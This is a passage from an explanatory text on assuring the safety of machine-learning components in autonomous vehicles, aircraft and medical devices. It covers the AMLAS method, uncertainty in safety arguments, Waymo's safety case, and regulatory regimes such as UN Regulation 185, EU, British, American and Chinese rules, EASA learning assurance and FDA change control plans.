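The standards leave developers to work out how to argue for a particular trained component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for doing this, developed at the University of York. It has six stages:

1. Engineers start from the vehicle's safety requirements and decide what the learned component must contribute. If a conventional monitor gives the taxi a second chance to detect a pedestrian, they can demand less of the network.
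2. They turn this into measurable requirements. "Identify pedestrians near the crossing" might become an accuracy of at least 93% and a position error of no more than five pixels, in all the lighting conditions the car will meet. Experts or simulations check that a component with these scores would make the vehicle safe.
3. They specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and divide the data into separate sets for training, internal testing and verification.
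4. They train the network, record why they chose its design and settings, and test it on the internal set.
5. People sufficiently independent of the developers verify each requirement by testing or proof, using data the developers have never seen.
6. Engineers install the component, test the complete system, and monitor whether their assumptions hold in service. If they tested the network only in daylight, the vehicle must respond when the light fades.

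Each stage ends with a template argument that the developers fill in. If they find a problem at one stage, they may have to return to an earlier one. For example, they may need to collect more data if a test fails in stage 5.

The data work in Stage 3 deserves as much attention as the training. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced labels chosen by majority vote among three eye specialists with labels the specialists agreed on together. They also mention a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came from patients who were 93.6% male. A high average score on similar data would be weak evidence that the model works well for women.

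*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies all six AMLAS stages to a simulated braking system and produces 34 items of evidence and documentation, even though the system's operational design domain is narrow. AMLAS requires developers to justify their accuracy requirement, but it can't supply the right number for a particular system. The SMIRK developers took their 93% requirement from an illustration in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in their own tests that it suited their system.

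The SMIRK safety case shows why an assessor needs to check which claim a monitor supports. SMIRK's anomaly detector rejects unfamiliar images, but it examines an image only after the main network has reported a pedestrian. It can therefore prevent needless braking but cannot make the car brake for a pedestrian the network has missed.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes the vehicle's safety requirements are correct. It focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) report in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* that people have since applied AMLAS in healthcare, aerospace and the car industry.

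### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case can be wrong about what good test results mean. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) examine three places where doubt can enter: the context, the evidence and the inference from one claim to another. For the taxi, the streets may differ from their description, the recordings may contain labelling errors, or a low miss rate may not lead to few crashes.

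They express part of the problem as a gap between two failure rates. Let F(i) be 1 if the detector fails on input i and 0 if it succeeds, and let P(i) be the probability of meeting that input in service. Then

actual rate = Σ P(i) × F(i)

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ F(j), over the n test inputs

A miss rate estimated from test recordings gives every input equal weight, however often such inputs occur on the road. Suppose an autonomous taxi's detector misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians by day and 10 in 10,000 at night. If 10% of the test recordings but 40% of the taxi's real encounters are at night, the estimate will be about 1.9 misses per 10,000 and the actual rate 4.6. More recordings with the same mix would make the developers more confident in the estimate without bringing it closer to the actual rate.

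Burton and Herd grade doubts on a four-level scale adapted from the economist Sheila Dow. Level 1 is chance in the world, and level 2 is the statistical uncertainty that a confidence interval measures. Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, as when a dataset has no night recordings. At level 4, people may not understand the situation well enough to know what evidence they need. The lack of a full definition of "pedestrian" is a level 4 doubt, and testing on labelled photographs cannot remove it. Burton and Herd suggest restricting where the system operates, continuing to collect observations in service, and requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not.

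Few safety cases put a number on confidence in the whole argument. If a main claim depends on ten others, each with a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true is about 60% if they are independent and could be as low as 50% if they aren't. To guarantee 95% for all ten, each would need a probability of 99.5%. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine such numbers, including Bayesian methods, but Burton and Herd point out that the inputs are partly matters of judgement. A precise total could hide how uncertain the weakest input is. The calculation can still show which claims matter most, provided nobody treats the result as a measurement.

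In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse what causes these uncertainties and identify extensions to conventional safety methods. They argue that developers should combine the extensions in one framework, and say this may go some way towards closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

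### Waymo's method and its critics

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case. The main claim is that Waymo's driverless service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides the hazards into those concerning the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. For each testing method, Waymo argues that the acceptance criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the criterion is met.

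Waymo notes, for example, that its scenario tests against the attentive-driver model cover only conflicts that someone else starts while the system is working normally. The tests also provide weaker evidence about the most severe crashes, so other methods have to cover the rest. Before a new release goes to the whole fleet, staff from across the company compare the results with targets set in advance. They make a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board, which gives final approval, according to Victor (2021), a safety researcher at the company.

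Waymo has published this method but not the full safety case. Outsiders can judge whether the structure makes sense, but they can't check whether the results support the claims because the evidence column in Waymo's template links to internal documents. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS" (automated driving system).

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and a neat tree of separate claims can make the case look stronger than it is. The taxi's developers could make this mistake by counting 300 successful track runs without asking what makes the detector miss people.

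Waymo responded by adding two columns to its template, one for limitations and one for counter-arguments. The writers must name alternatives to their approach and explain why they rejected them. They also work separately from the people who run the tests, which Favarò and colleagues say helps them find "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim. For the taxi, one defeater is that heavy spray could blind the camera and the lidar at the same time. The developers would have to test both sensors in spray, restrict when the taxi can operate in rain, or weaken the claim.

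A counter-argument column helps only if someone fills it with serious objections. Waymo's reviewers include the owners of the test methods, who know them best, and another reviewer who checks for bias, but all of them work for the company. Language models can now write such objections, known as defeaters, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to judge their quality automatically.

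### Outside audits and field indicators

An outside assessor has less reason to defend the design, but the developer often chooses and pays the assessor, who may hesitate to fail a customer. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme, but did not state who paid for the audit. The auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff over several months. They confirmed that Waymo's processes followed an industry consortium's guidance on assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard that covers safety cases.

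The audit is useful evidence that Waymo consistently follows a recognised procedure. It covered how the company manages and assesses its safety case, which is a narrower question than whether the cars are safe. TÜV SÜD also found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice, but the remote assistant's mistake about the Austin school bus came two months after the announcement. One error doesn't show that the audit was wrong, but such errors can still happen in a programme that passes an audit. An assessor chosen by a regulator, with access to the test data and the freedom to run new tests, would provide stronger evidence.

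A safety performance indicator is a measurement taken in service, with a limit attached, that shows whether a particular claim still appears to hold. It doesn't depend on an assessor's opinion. For the taxi's detector, the company could count how often the lidar monitor brakes for a pedestrian the detector missed. The claim allows five misses per million miles. If the claim were true, a million miles would produce ten or more of these interventions only about 3% of the time, so a count that high should prompt the company to re-examine the claim and perhaps restrict the fleet.

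This is much faster than waiting for crashes. A fleet of 200 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover a million miles in about five weeks, but would take six years to cover the 60 million miles needed to check the main claim directly. However, the count leaves out any pedestrian whom both the detector and the monitor miss. Engineers could look for these misses by having people review a random sample of recordings.

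An indicator also protects only against failures that someone has thought to write a claim about. A limit on the number of times Waymo's cars passed a stopped school bus could have exposed the August 2025 fault early, provided the company could reliably detect each violation. If its software didn't classify these passes as violations, the count would have stayed at zero until school officials reported them.

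## What regulators require of automated road vehicles

Waymo wrote its safety case voluntarily, but new United Nations rules will require a company to have one before it can sell an automated vehicle in much of the world. A UN forum on vehicle regulation voted for the rules on 24 June 2026. They come in two versions with a shared technical basis: Regulation No. 185, for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which is open to countries that don't, including the United States.

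### Which countries the UN rules bind

The two versions have different legal force because they belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, including the EU, Japan and Britain. A vehicle approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The global regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that doesn't require countries to recognize each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada were among the 13 countries that voted for the global regulation.

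Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global regulations as non-binding templates. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the text. A country that decides it can't do so only has to give its reasons in writing.

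Regulation 185 is not yet in force either. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object within six months, by 30 January 2027. Any party can also opt out. Thirteen objections are unlikely after a unanimous vote, and a UN official told reporters that he expected the regulation to take effect in January.

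Mutual recognition means that people in one country rely on an assessor in another. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also apply to authorities that only receive an approval. The British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. Manufacturers can choose where to apply, so the least strict competent authority determines how strict the system is.

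### What a manufacturer has to show

The UN rules cover systems that do all the driving within their operational design domain, whether or not a person must be ready to take over when asked, but not systems that a driver has to supervise. An automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. The rules set no single numerical threshold (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that they rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service.

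Regulators first require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the product, from design to the last vehicle on the road, as UN News reports. Auditors examine how a company finds hazards, who decides what to do about them, and how it learns from incidents. Uber's fatal crash in Arizona shows why this matters, because the company had decided to delay the car's emergency response.

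The manufacturer then submits its safety case. A type-approval authority reviews it under Regulation 185, but a country that adopts the global version can designate another assessor.

The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer must explain how it finds and selects scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and failures such as a dead sensor. The tests must give "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including those at and beyond the edge of the operational design domain. Assessors judge the coverage of all the tests together, so track tests can fill a gap in the simulations.

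The manufacturer also chooses how to measure coverage and how much is enough. Suppose the taxi's developers list four light conditions, three kinds of weather, five road types and six kinds of road user, which makes 360 combinations. They run one test of each and report 100% coverage. If the taxi hits a cyclist in one of every hundred encounters on a wet roundabout at night, the single test of that combination has a 99% chance of missing the fault. An assessor therefore needs to ask how many tests each combination had and what the list leaves out. In Waymo's own review, a quarter of the relevant simulated collisions were of types missing from its catalogue.

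Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, also writes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. The paragraphs it quotes don't support this, because they list real-world testing as one of the three sources of evidence. A mileage total would be weak evidence without a description of the driving conditions, but a long crash record can reveal faults that no list of scenarios includes.

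GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British paper from September that compares Regulation 185's requirements for manufacturers with its assessment provisions. According to the paper, some of each have no counterpart in the other. An authority can still ask about a requirement that has no assessment provision, but two authorities may ask for quite different evidence.

### Monitoring and recording after approval

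Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events. The definition of a reportable event matters as much here as in American crash data. If an automated system can't continue, it must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", usually a stop, and the manufacturer must report any failure to do so. But a paper from the engineering society SAE, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), points out that the text doesn't require a report when the vehicle stops in a dangerous place. A taxi that stops in a freeway lane, as a Waymo did in October 2025, might therefore count as having reached the required condition.

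The European Commission has studied which measurements could warn of crashes before they occur. The study, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, used recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance measure would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. Distance is therefore a useful signal of danger in human driving, but automated vehicles may have different faults, such as driving past a stopped school bus while keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

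Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data. A proposal from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specifies camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In the Uber crash, that would have included the moment the software first detected Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. Investigators would need a longer recording to find out why a car entered a closed road a minute before the event.

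### The European Union's own approval

The EU has allowed national authorities to approve driverless vehicles since 2022 under Regulation 2022/1426, without waiting for UN rules. According to the regulation, automated driving is too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone, so the manufacturer must also document that its system is free of unreasonable risk to passengers and other road users throughout its life. *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*, from the German vehicle authority KBA, describes approvals for small series, which general EU rules limit to 1,500 cars of one type a year. A company needs a certificate for its safety management system before it can apply. The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*.

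The 2022 text left manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, but a footnote gave an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, about a third of the American road death rate calculated earlier. By the zero-failure calculation, demonstrating this figure with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years, so no company could show by test driving before release that its cars meet the figure.

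The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group in Brussels, objected to the manufacturer's role in its comments on the draft rules. ETSC wrote that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should show that they meet them. It also complained that the draft required cars to anticipate hazards without specifying how to verify this. The British paper found the same kind of gap in the UN text four years after the EU adopted its regulation.

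Setting a number would not make compliance easier to demonstrate, but the council is right on the principle. A manufacturer that picks its own criterion has a reason to pick one its evidence supports. A regulator could set the level and still accept indirect evidence that a vehicle meets it, as aviation regulators do.

### Eriksson's laboratory on the road

If an authority can't establish a vehicle's safety before release, part of the test has to happen afterwards. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that Regulation 2022/1426 works this way. He starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's account of why algorithms are hard to inspect: companies keep them secret, most people lack the training to read them, and a learned model's workings don't match human ways of reasoning. Eriksson adds that some behaviour emerges only when a vehicle meets other people on an open road, so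 publishing the code would not remove this source of opacity.

He finds three responses in the regulation. Operational design domains limit where the vehicle may drive. Scenario tests assess how the whole vehicle behaves instead of how each part works. Road tests and monitoring after sale remove the distinction between testing and use. He concludes that the public have become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory" and that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty it starts with.

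The statistics support much of this. In the earlier example of a fleet released in stages, the first stage exposed the public to the software when its safety was most uncertain, because only driving could reduce that uncertainty. But regimes without type approval also expose the public in this way, as when Uber and Cruise tested their vehicles among the public in American cities. Under type approval, an authority must at least approve a vehicle before the company can put it on the road.

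Regulators can also limit the harm from a mistaken approval by capping the number of vehicles. Suppose 1,500 approved taxis each drive 50,000 miles a year, or 75 million miles together, and cause five times as many deaths per mile as American drivers. They would be expected to cause about four deaths a year, whereas 150,000 such taxis would be expected to cause more than 400. A cap therefore gives an authority time to notice its mistake, provided that it receives the data and acts on them.

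Eriksson's strongest point is that pedestrians, unlike passengers, have no say in whether they encounter a driverless taxi. Regulators can't ask every pedestrian for consent, but they can publish what they know about the risk. This is difficult when a company keeps its whole safety case confidential.

### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which the company now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, controls steering, acceleration and braking, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Regulation 185 and Regulation 2022/1426 therefore don't apply. UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, covers supervised systems instead. It has sections on validating a system, monitoring it in use and identifying its software version.

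Tesla wanted functions that the existing rules did not allow, so it also turned to Article 39 of the EU's main type-approval law, which covers new technology. The manufacturer must describe how its product departs from the rules and submit test results showing that it is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country unless other countries choose to accept it. Approval across the EU requires a decision by the European Commission, after a vote by the member states that needs a qualified majority of 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If the Commission refuses, the national authority must revoke its approval six months later.

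The Dutch vehicle authority approved the system in spring 2026. The states may vote on it on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published two weeks before that date.

Tesla's main public evidence is its crash record in North America. In late 2025 it reported about one major collision per 5 million miles with the system switched on, compared with one per 700,000 miles for American drivers in general. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla's cars are newer than average and drivers, who decide when to use the system, may switch it off in difficult conditions.

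The crash record of a supervised system also reflects the software and the human together. Suppose the software alone would cause a major collision every 50,000 miles, and drivers prevent 99% of them, leaving one per 5 million miles. If drivers come to trust the car and prevent only 95%, the rate rises to one per million miles with the same software. Even people hired to watch the road can stop paying attention, as the Uber operator did when she looked at her phone. A good record among attentive early users is therefore weak evidence of how safe the system will be once drivers are used to it.

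European streets add a distribution shift. Many have more cyclists and less room than the American roads where Tesla collected most of its data, and signs and priority rules vary between countries. An authority would need European results, broken down by road type, to judge whether the American figures apply there.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects to the approval procedure as well as the product. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it warned that an unelected committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on a single national decision. In a June letter to transport ministers, it said that an American crash had exposed a gap in European oversight.

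Tesla had already argued in 2025 that some European rules were out of date, and that changing its system to follow them exactly would make it less safe. This is possible, since a rule written for simpler technology can forbid a sensible manoeuvre. But it would justify letting Tesla show equivalent safety by other means, which Article 39 already allows. The complaint about secrecy is stronger than the one about a single national decision, which other countries can reject in the vote. Outside researchers can't check a claim of equivalent safety without seeing the tests, and they were able to find many of the problems in Waymo's data because Waymo had published it.

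### Great Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation as well as type approval before it may legally drive itself in Great Britain. The government must authorise it as able to travel "safely and legally" without human control or monitoring. A named company takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives while the system is on. A service with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator.

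Officials will judge whether a vehicle drives "safely" against the Statement of Safety Principles, on which the government consulted in 2026. The Statement uses the standard of a competent and careful driver. The Scottish Law Commission, whose joint report with its English counterpart led to the Act, also considered requiring a vehicle to be safer than the average driver, or as safe as a human who never causes an accident through their own fault. Some consultees thought all three standards were too low. The no-fault standard is attractive for a driverless taxi, since most crashes in Waymo's record began with somebody else's mistake. Taken literally, though, it would fail the whole fleet for a single crash caused by the software, however many miles the fleet had driven.

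The Act is unusually strict about safety information, and a company that withholds it from the authorities or gives them false information can commit a crime. This is meant to deter conduct like that of Cruise, whose reports to American officials left out that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes, not to assign blame, as Britain has long had for aircraft, ships and trains.

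Much of this still depends on secondary legislation. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements at the approval stage and the Act to govern authorisation, operators and enforcement. The government has said it aims to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

### The United States

American law divides vehicle regulation between the federal government and the states. In older guidance, NHTSA describes itself as responsible for the design and performance of vehicles, while states regulate drivers and vehicle operation. An automated system is both equipment and driver, so neither level of government is clearly responsible for regulating all of it.

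At the federal level, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against safety standards for features such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of these standards tests whether software can recognise a pedestrian. A driverless taxi built from an ordinary car can therefore meet all of them, and its maker needs no federal permission to put it on the road. A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may fail standards written for human drivers, but its maker can ask for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

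In September 2025, NHTSA announced three rulemakings to adapt federal vehicle safety standards, including those on gear selection, windscreen wipers and lighting. These changes would remove obstacles to driverless designs but would not set a standard for how well the vehicles drive. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would require manufacturers to have a safety case, bringing American law closer to the UN approach.

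NHTSA has begun to rewrite its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long request for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter. The proposed chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, emergency responders and work zones, and several of them cover areas where Waymo's cars have recently failed. But companies can ignore the guidance. The binding federal tools are still the crash-reporting order and the power to investigate defects and order recalls, which take effect only after vehicles are in use.

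States fill some of the gap, but their rules differ widely. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. A company that carries paying passengers also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorisation for commercial driverless service. The application relies largely on the company's own statement that its cars can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely if the system fails.

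California can act much faster than the federal recall process. The state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways eight days before Waymo filed its recall. But the order covered only California, so a company that disagreed with it could have kept driving on freeways in Phoenix.

### China

China voted for the global regulation but is writing its own rules. At a UN meeting in January 2026, its representative said the national regulation would be based on the global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. China then announced safety rules for automated driving in August.

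More detailed provisions could address the safety council's complaint that manufacturers have too much say in what counts as safe. A fixed test is easier to check than a safety case and its result is harder to dispute, but developers can tune their software to pass it. Outsiders will struggle to judge how well the Chinese rules work until the government publishes crash data.

### When the approved software changes

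Type approval depends on each vehicle sold matching the one the authority examined, but an automated vehicle may get new software every few weeks. UN Regulation 156, which already applies to new cars in Europe and Japan, therefore requires manufacturers to have a certified process for managing updates. For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether the change affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must apply for an extension of the approval before installing the update; otherwise, it keeps a record and installs the update.

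The manufacturer therefore makes the first judgement, which is difficult with learned software. Under type approval, Waymo's engineers might have seen the release that led to the school-bus violations as a routine improvement and not asked for an extension. Even if they had, an assessor would have caught the fault only with a test that included a car waiting for a school bus.

Strict re-approval also delays safety fixes. If an extension took six weeks, cars with a known fault would have to keep driving with it, or stay off the affected roads, for six weeks after the fix was ready. An authority could reasonably allow urgent fixes immediately and check them for side effects afterwards.

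The Netherlands has proposed relying more on company audits. Its October 2026 paper, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, describes an "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. A manufacturer with such a system would not need a new approval for each model update. This would suit companies that retrain often, but an audit of procedures can't show that a specific new version is safe. Passing the audit justifies confidence in new versions only if there is evidence that companies that pass rarely release versions worse than the ones they replace.

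End-to-end networks make the problem harder because no part of the network has a fixed function, so a manufacturer cannot show that an update leaves a particular part's function unchanged. Japan has asked the UN group to consider specific requirements for these networks. Its paper mentions poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident, as well as benefits such as less dependence on detailed maps.

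China has the strictest rules on software updates. Since 2022, its industry ministry has had to approve any update that affects automated driving functions. In the United States, a company can install an update without seeking federal approval.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who decides on release | Acceptance criterion | Evidence before release | Software updates | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
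| UN Regulation 185 (expected January 2027) | A national authority, whose approval other parties recognise | At least a competent and careful driver; no unreasonable risk | Safety management audit, safety case, tests | New approval step if approved features change | Report to the authority, which can withdraw approval |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national authority | No unreasonable risk; the manufacturer proposes the measure | Certified safety management, documentation, tests | As above | As above |
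| EU exemption for new technology (Tesla) | A national authority, then the Commission after a vote | At least as safe as existing rules require | Test results showing equivalent safety | As above | The authority can restrict or withdraw approval |
| Great Britain (not fully in force) | The government | Safe and legal driving, judged against the safety principles | Type approval and a separate authorisation | Details await secondary legislation | Fines, suspension or withdrawal; independent inspectors |
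| United States, federal | The manufacturer | None for automated driving | None that an official must review | No approval | Crash reports, investigation, recall |
| California | State agencies | No fixed number | Permits in stages | Changes to the operational design domain need permission | Permit restricted or suspended |
| China | The industry ministry | National rules based on the UN text | Approval by the ministry | Ministry approves automated driving updates | Recall |

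The regimes differ most when there is little evidence. Suppose the taxi company has driven a million miles without a serious crash and wants to expand to a new city. That record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above three serious crashes per million miles, six times the company's limit of 0.5. A type-approval authority can refuse on that ground alone, because the company has to show that its taxis are safe. NHTSA can't, because it would first have to find a defect, and a lack of evidence doesn't count as one. The American approach therefore gets both safe and unsafe taxis onto the road sooner. Waymo's record shows the benefit, but Waymo chose to measure its cars carefully and publish the results, which federal law did not require.

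## What regulators require in aviation, medicine and machinery

Aviation regulators are moving more slowly than road regulators, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) draft AI rules are not yet binding. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded in September. A second proposal will then apply the general requirements to each field of aviation.

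### How much the system does by itself

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI by the role left to people. The last column of the table applies these levels to a hypothetical camera system for landing.

| Level | What the AI does | Landing example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Filters stored camera images after the flight |
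| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Marks the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers towards the runway while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands an aircraft that has no pilot |

Level 3 is divided by whether a person can still override the system. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a Spanish flying school says that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 or overridable Level 3 systems before 2035, and none for other Level 3 systems until 2050.

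The level alone does not show how dangerous an error would be, so EASA also considers the safety impact. A Level 1 display that marks a taxiway as the runway could lead a pilot into a serious accident. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. An airliner on a normal approach descends at about 3.7 m/s, so at a height of 60 metres it is 16 seconds from the ground. A pilot who takes five seconds to notice an error and react has lost 18 metres.

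The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach a decision. Taken literally, this second objection would exclude almost any neural network that interprets images. It is strongest for systems that act by themselves. If a system only marks the runway on a display, the pilot can compare the marking with the view through the window when the runway is visible.

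### A runway detector under learning assurance

EASA calls its alternative to tracing requirements into code "learning assurance". According to an early description quoted by Aviation Today (2021), learning assurance focuses on the data, the training and the verification of both. In that description, the main difficulty is guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on new data.

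Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists visual landing among the agency's concrete use cases. Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a network that finds the corners of a runway, like the one in the Stanford and Airbus experiment described earlier. The work would run roughly as follows:

1. State the function, its level and what pilots must not use it for.
2. Define the operational domain, for example paved runways at least 30 metres wide, in daylight, from 5 kilometres away, without snow.
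3. Set measurable requirements for missed runways and for errors in the corners' positions.
4. Collect data that represent the whole domain, check the labels, and keep the training, validation and test sets independent.
5. Train the network and record the choices made.
6. Test how well it generalises and how it responds to disturbances such as glare.
7. Install it on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because converting the weights to a shorter number format can change the output.
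8. Monitor it in service for falling performance and for conditions outside the domain.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong, because if images of one airport appear in both the training and the test set, the network can pass the test by recognising that airport's hangars. The manufacturer should therefore divide the data by airport rather than by image.

For the sixth step, an applicant needs a number for generalisation. If the test cases are independent and come from the same conditions as those in service, then with confidence 1 − δ

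true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

where n is the number of test cases. A network that misses the runway in 2% of 10,000 images would have a true miss rate below 3.2%, with 95% confidence. If it missed none, the zero-failure calculation would give a much better limit of 0.03%.

Both figures are valid only if the images are independent, and images from the same approach are not. The 10,000 images might come from 50 approaches to five airports. If the network's misses depend on the approach, perhaps because the sun is low throughout, the manufacturer effectively has 50 test cases, and zero misses supports only a miss rate below about 6%. If the misses depend on the airport, there are only five test cases, and the limit rises to 45%. The number of airports is therefore more useful to an assessor than the number of images.

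EASA told Halldale that its proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Engineers may retrain the runway detector on the ground and install the new version through a documented change process, but the installed version does not change in flight.

### The industry standard and the American roadmap

The standard meant to fill in the details is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International, created in 2019, is writing it. It would link the existing standards for aircraft systems with those for software, which do not provide for a component defined by data. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish the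 standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report that month still listed it as under development (EUROCAE, 2026).

Work on less familiar methods is further behind. For June 2027, EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. In June 2026, EASA extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3, and took comments until August.

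The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan and sets no requirements. It separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes during use, and proposes starting with learned AI in low-risk applications. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the leaders of the two agencies will regularly review progress on certification and flight-deck automation.

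Airliners have landed automatically for decades using radio guidance and conventional software, which regulators have certified. Using machine learning to interpret camera images is new. Airbus landed a test aircraft automatically with cameras in 2020, but a few successful flights provide almost no evidence about rare failures, and EASA lists visual landing as a use case, not as an approved product. For now, applicants have to agree on a method with the authority case by case, as Collins Aerospace did with the FAA for its neural network that suggests cruising altitudes.

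### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a new application when a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a stated range of changes before the manufacturer makes them. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a plan can be part of any of the FDA's three main applications, which cover devices similar to one already on sale, new types of device with moderate risk, and devices with the highest risk.

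Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of a plan: the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their effects. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable duties. A 2022 statute gives the FDA the power to approve a plan.

A hypothetical insulin pump for adults uses a trained network to predict the patient's blood sugar 30 minutes ahead, and conventional code to set the dose and enforce a maximum. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the network on new recordings from adults who use the same sensor. To release a new version, it must show with 95% confidence that the network predicts more than 90% of dangerous lows, both overall and among patients over 70.

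The retrained network predicts 920 of 1,000 lows in the test recordings, which just meets the overall requirement. Among patients over 70 it also predicts 92%, but with only 100 lows in that group, the manufacturer can be confident only that the true rate is at least about 86%. It therefore has to collect more recordings from older patients and test again. If the network passes, the manufacturer can install it without another application.

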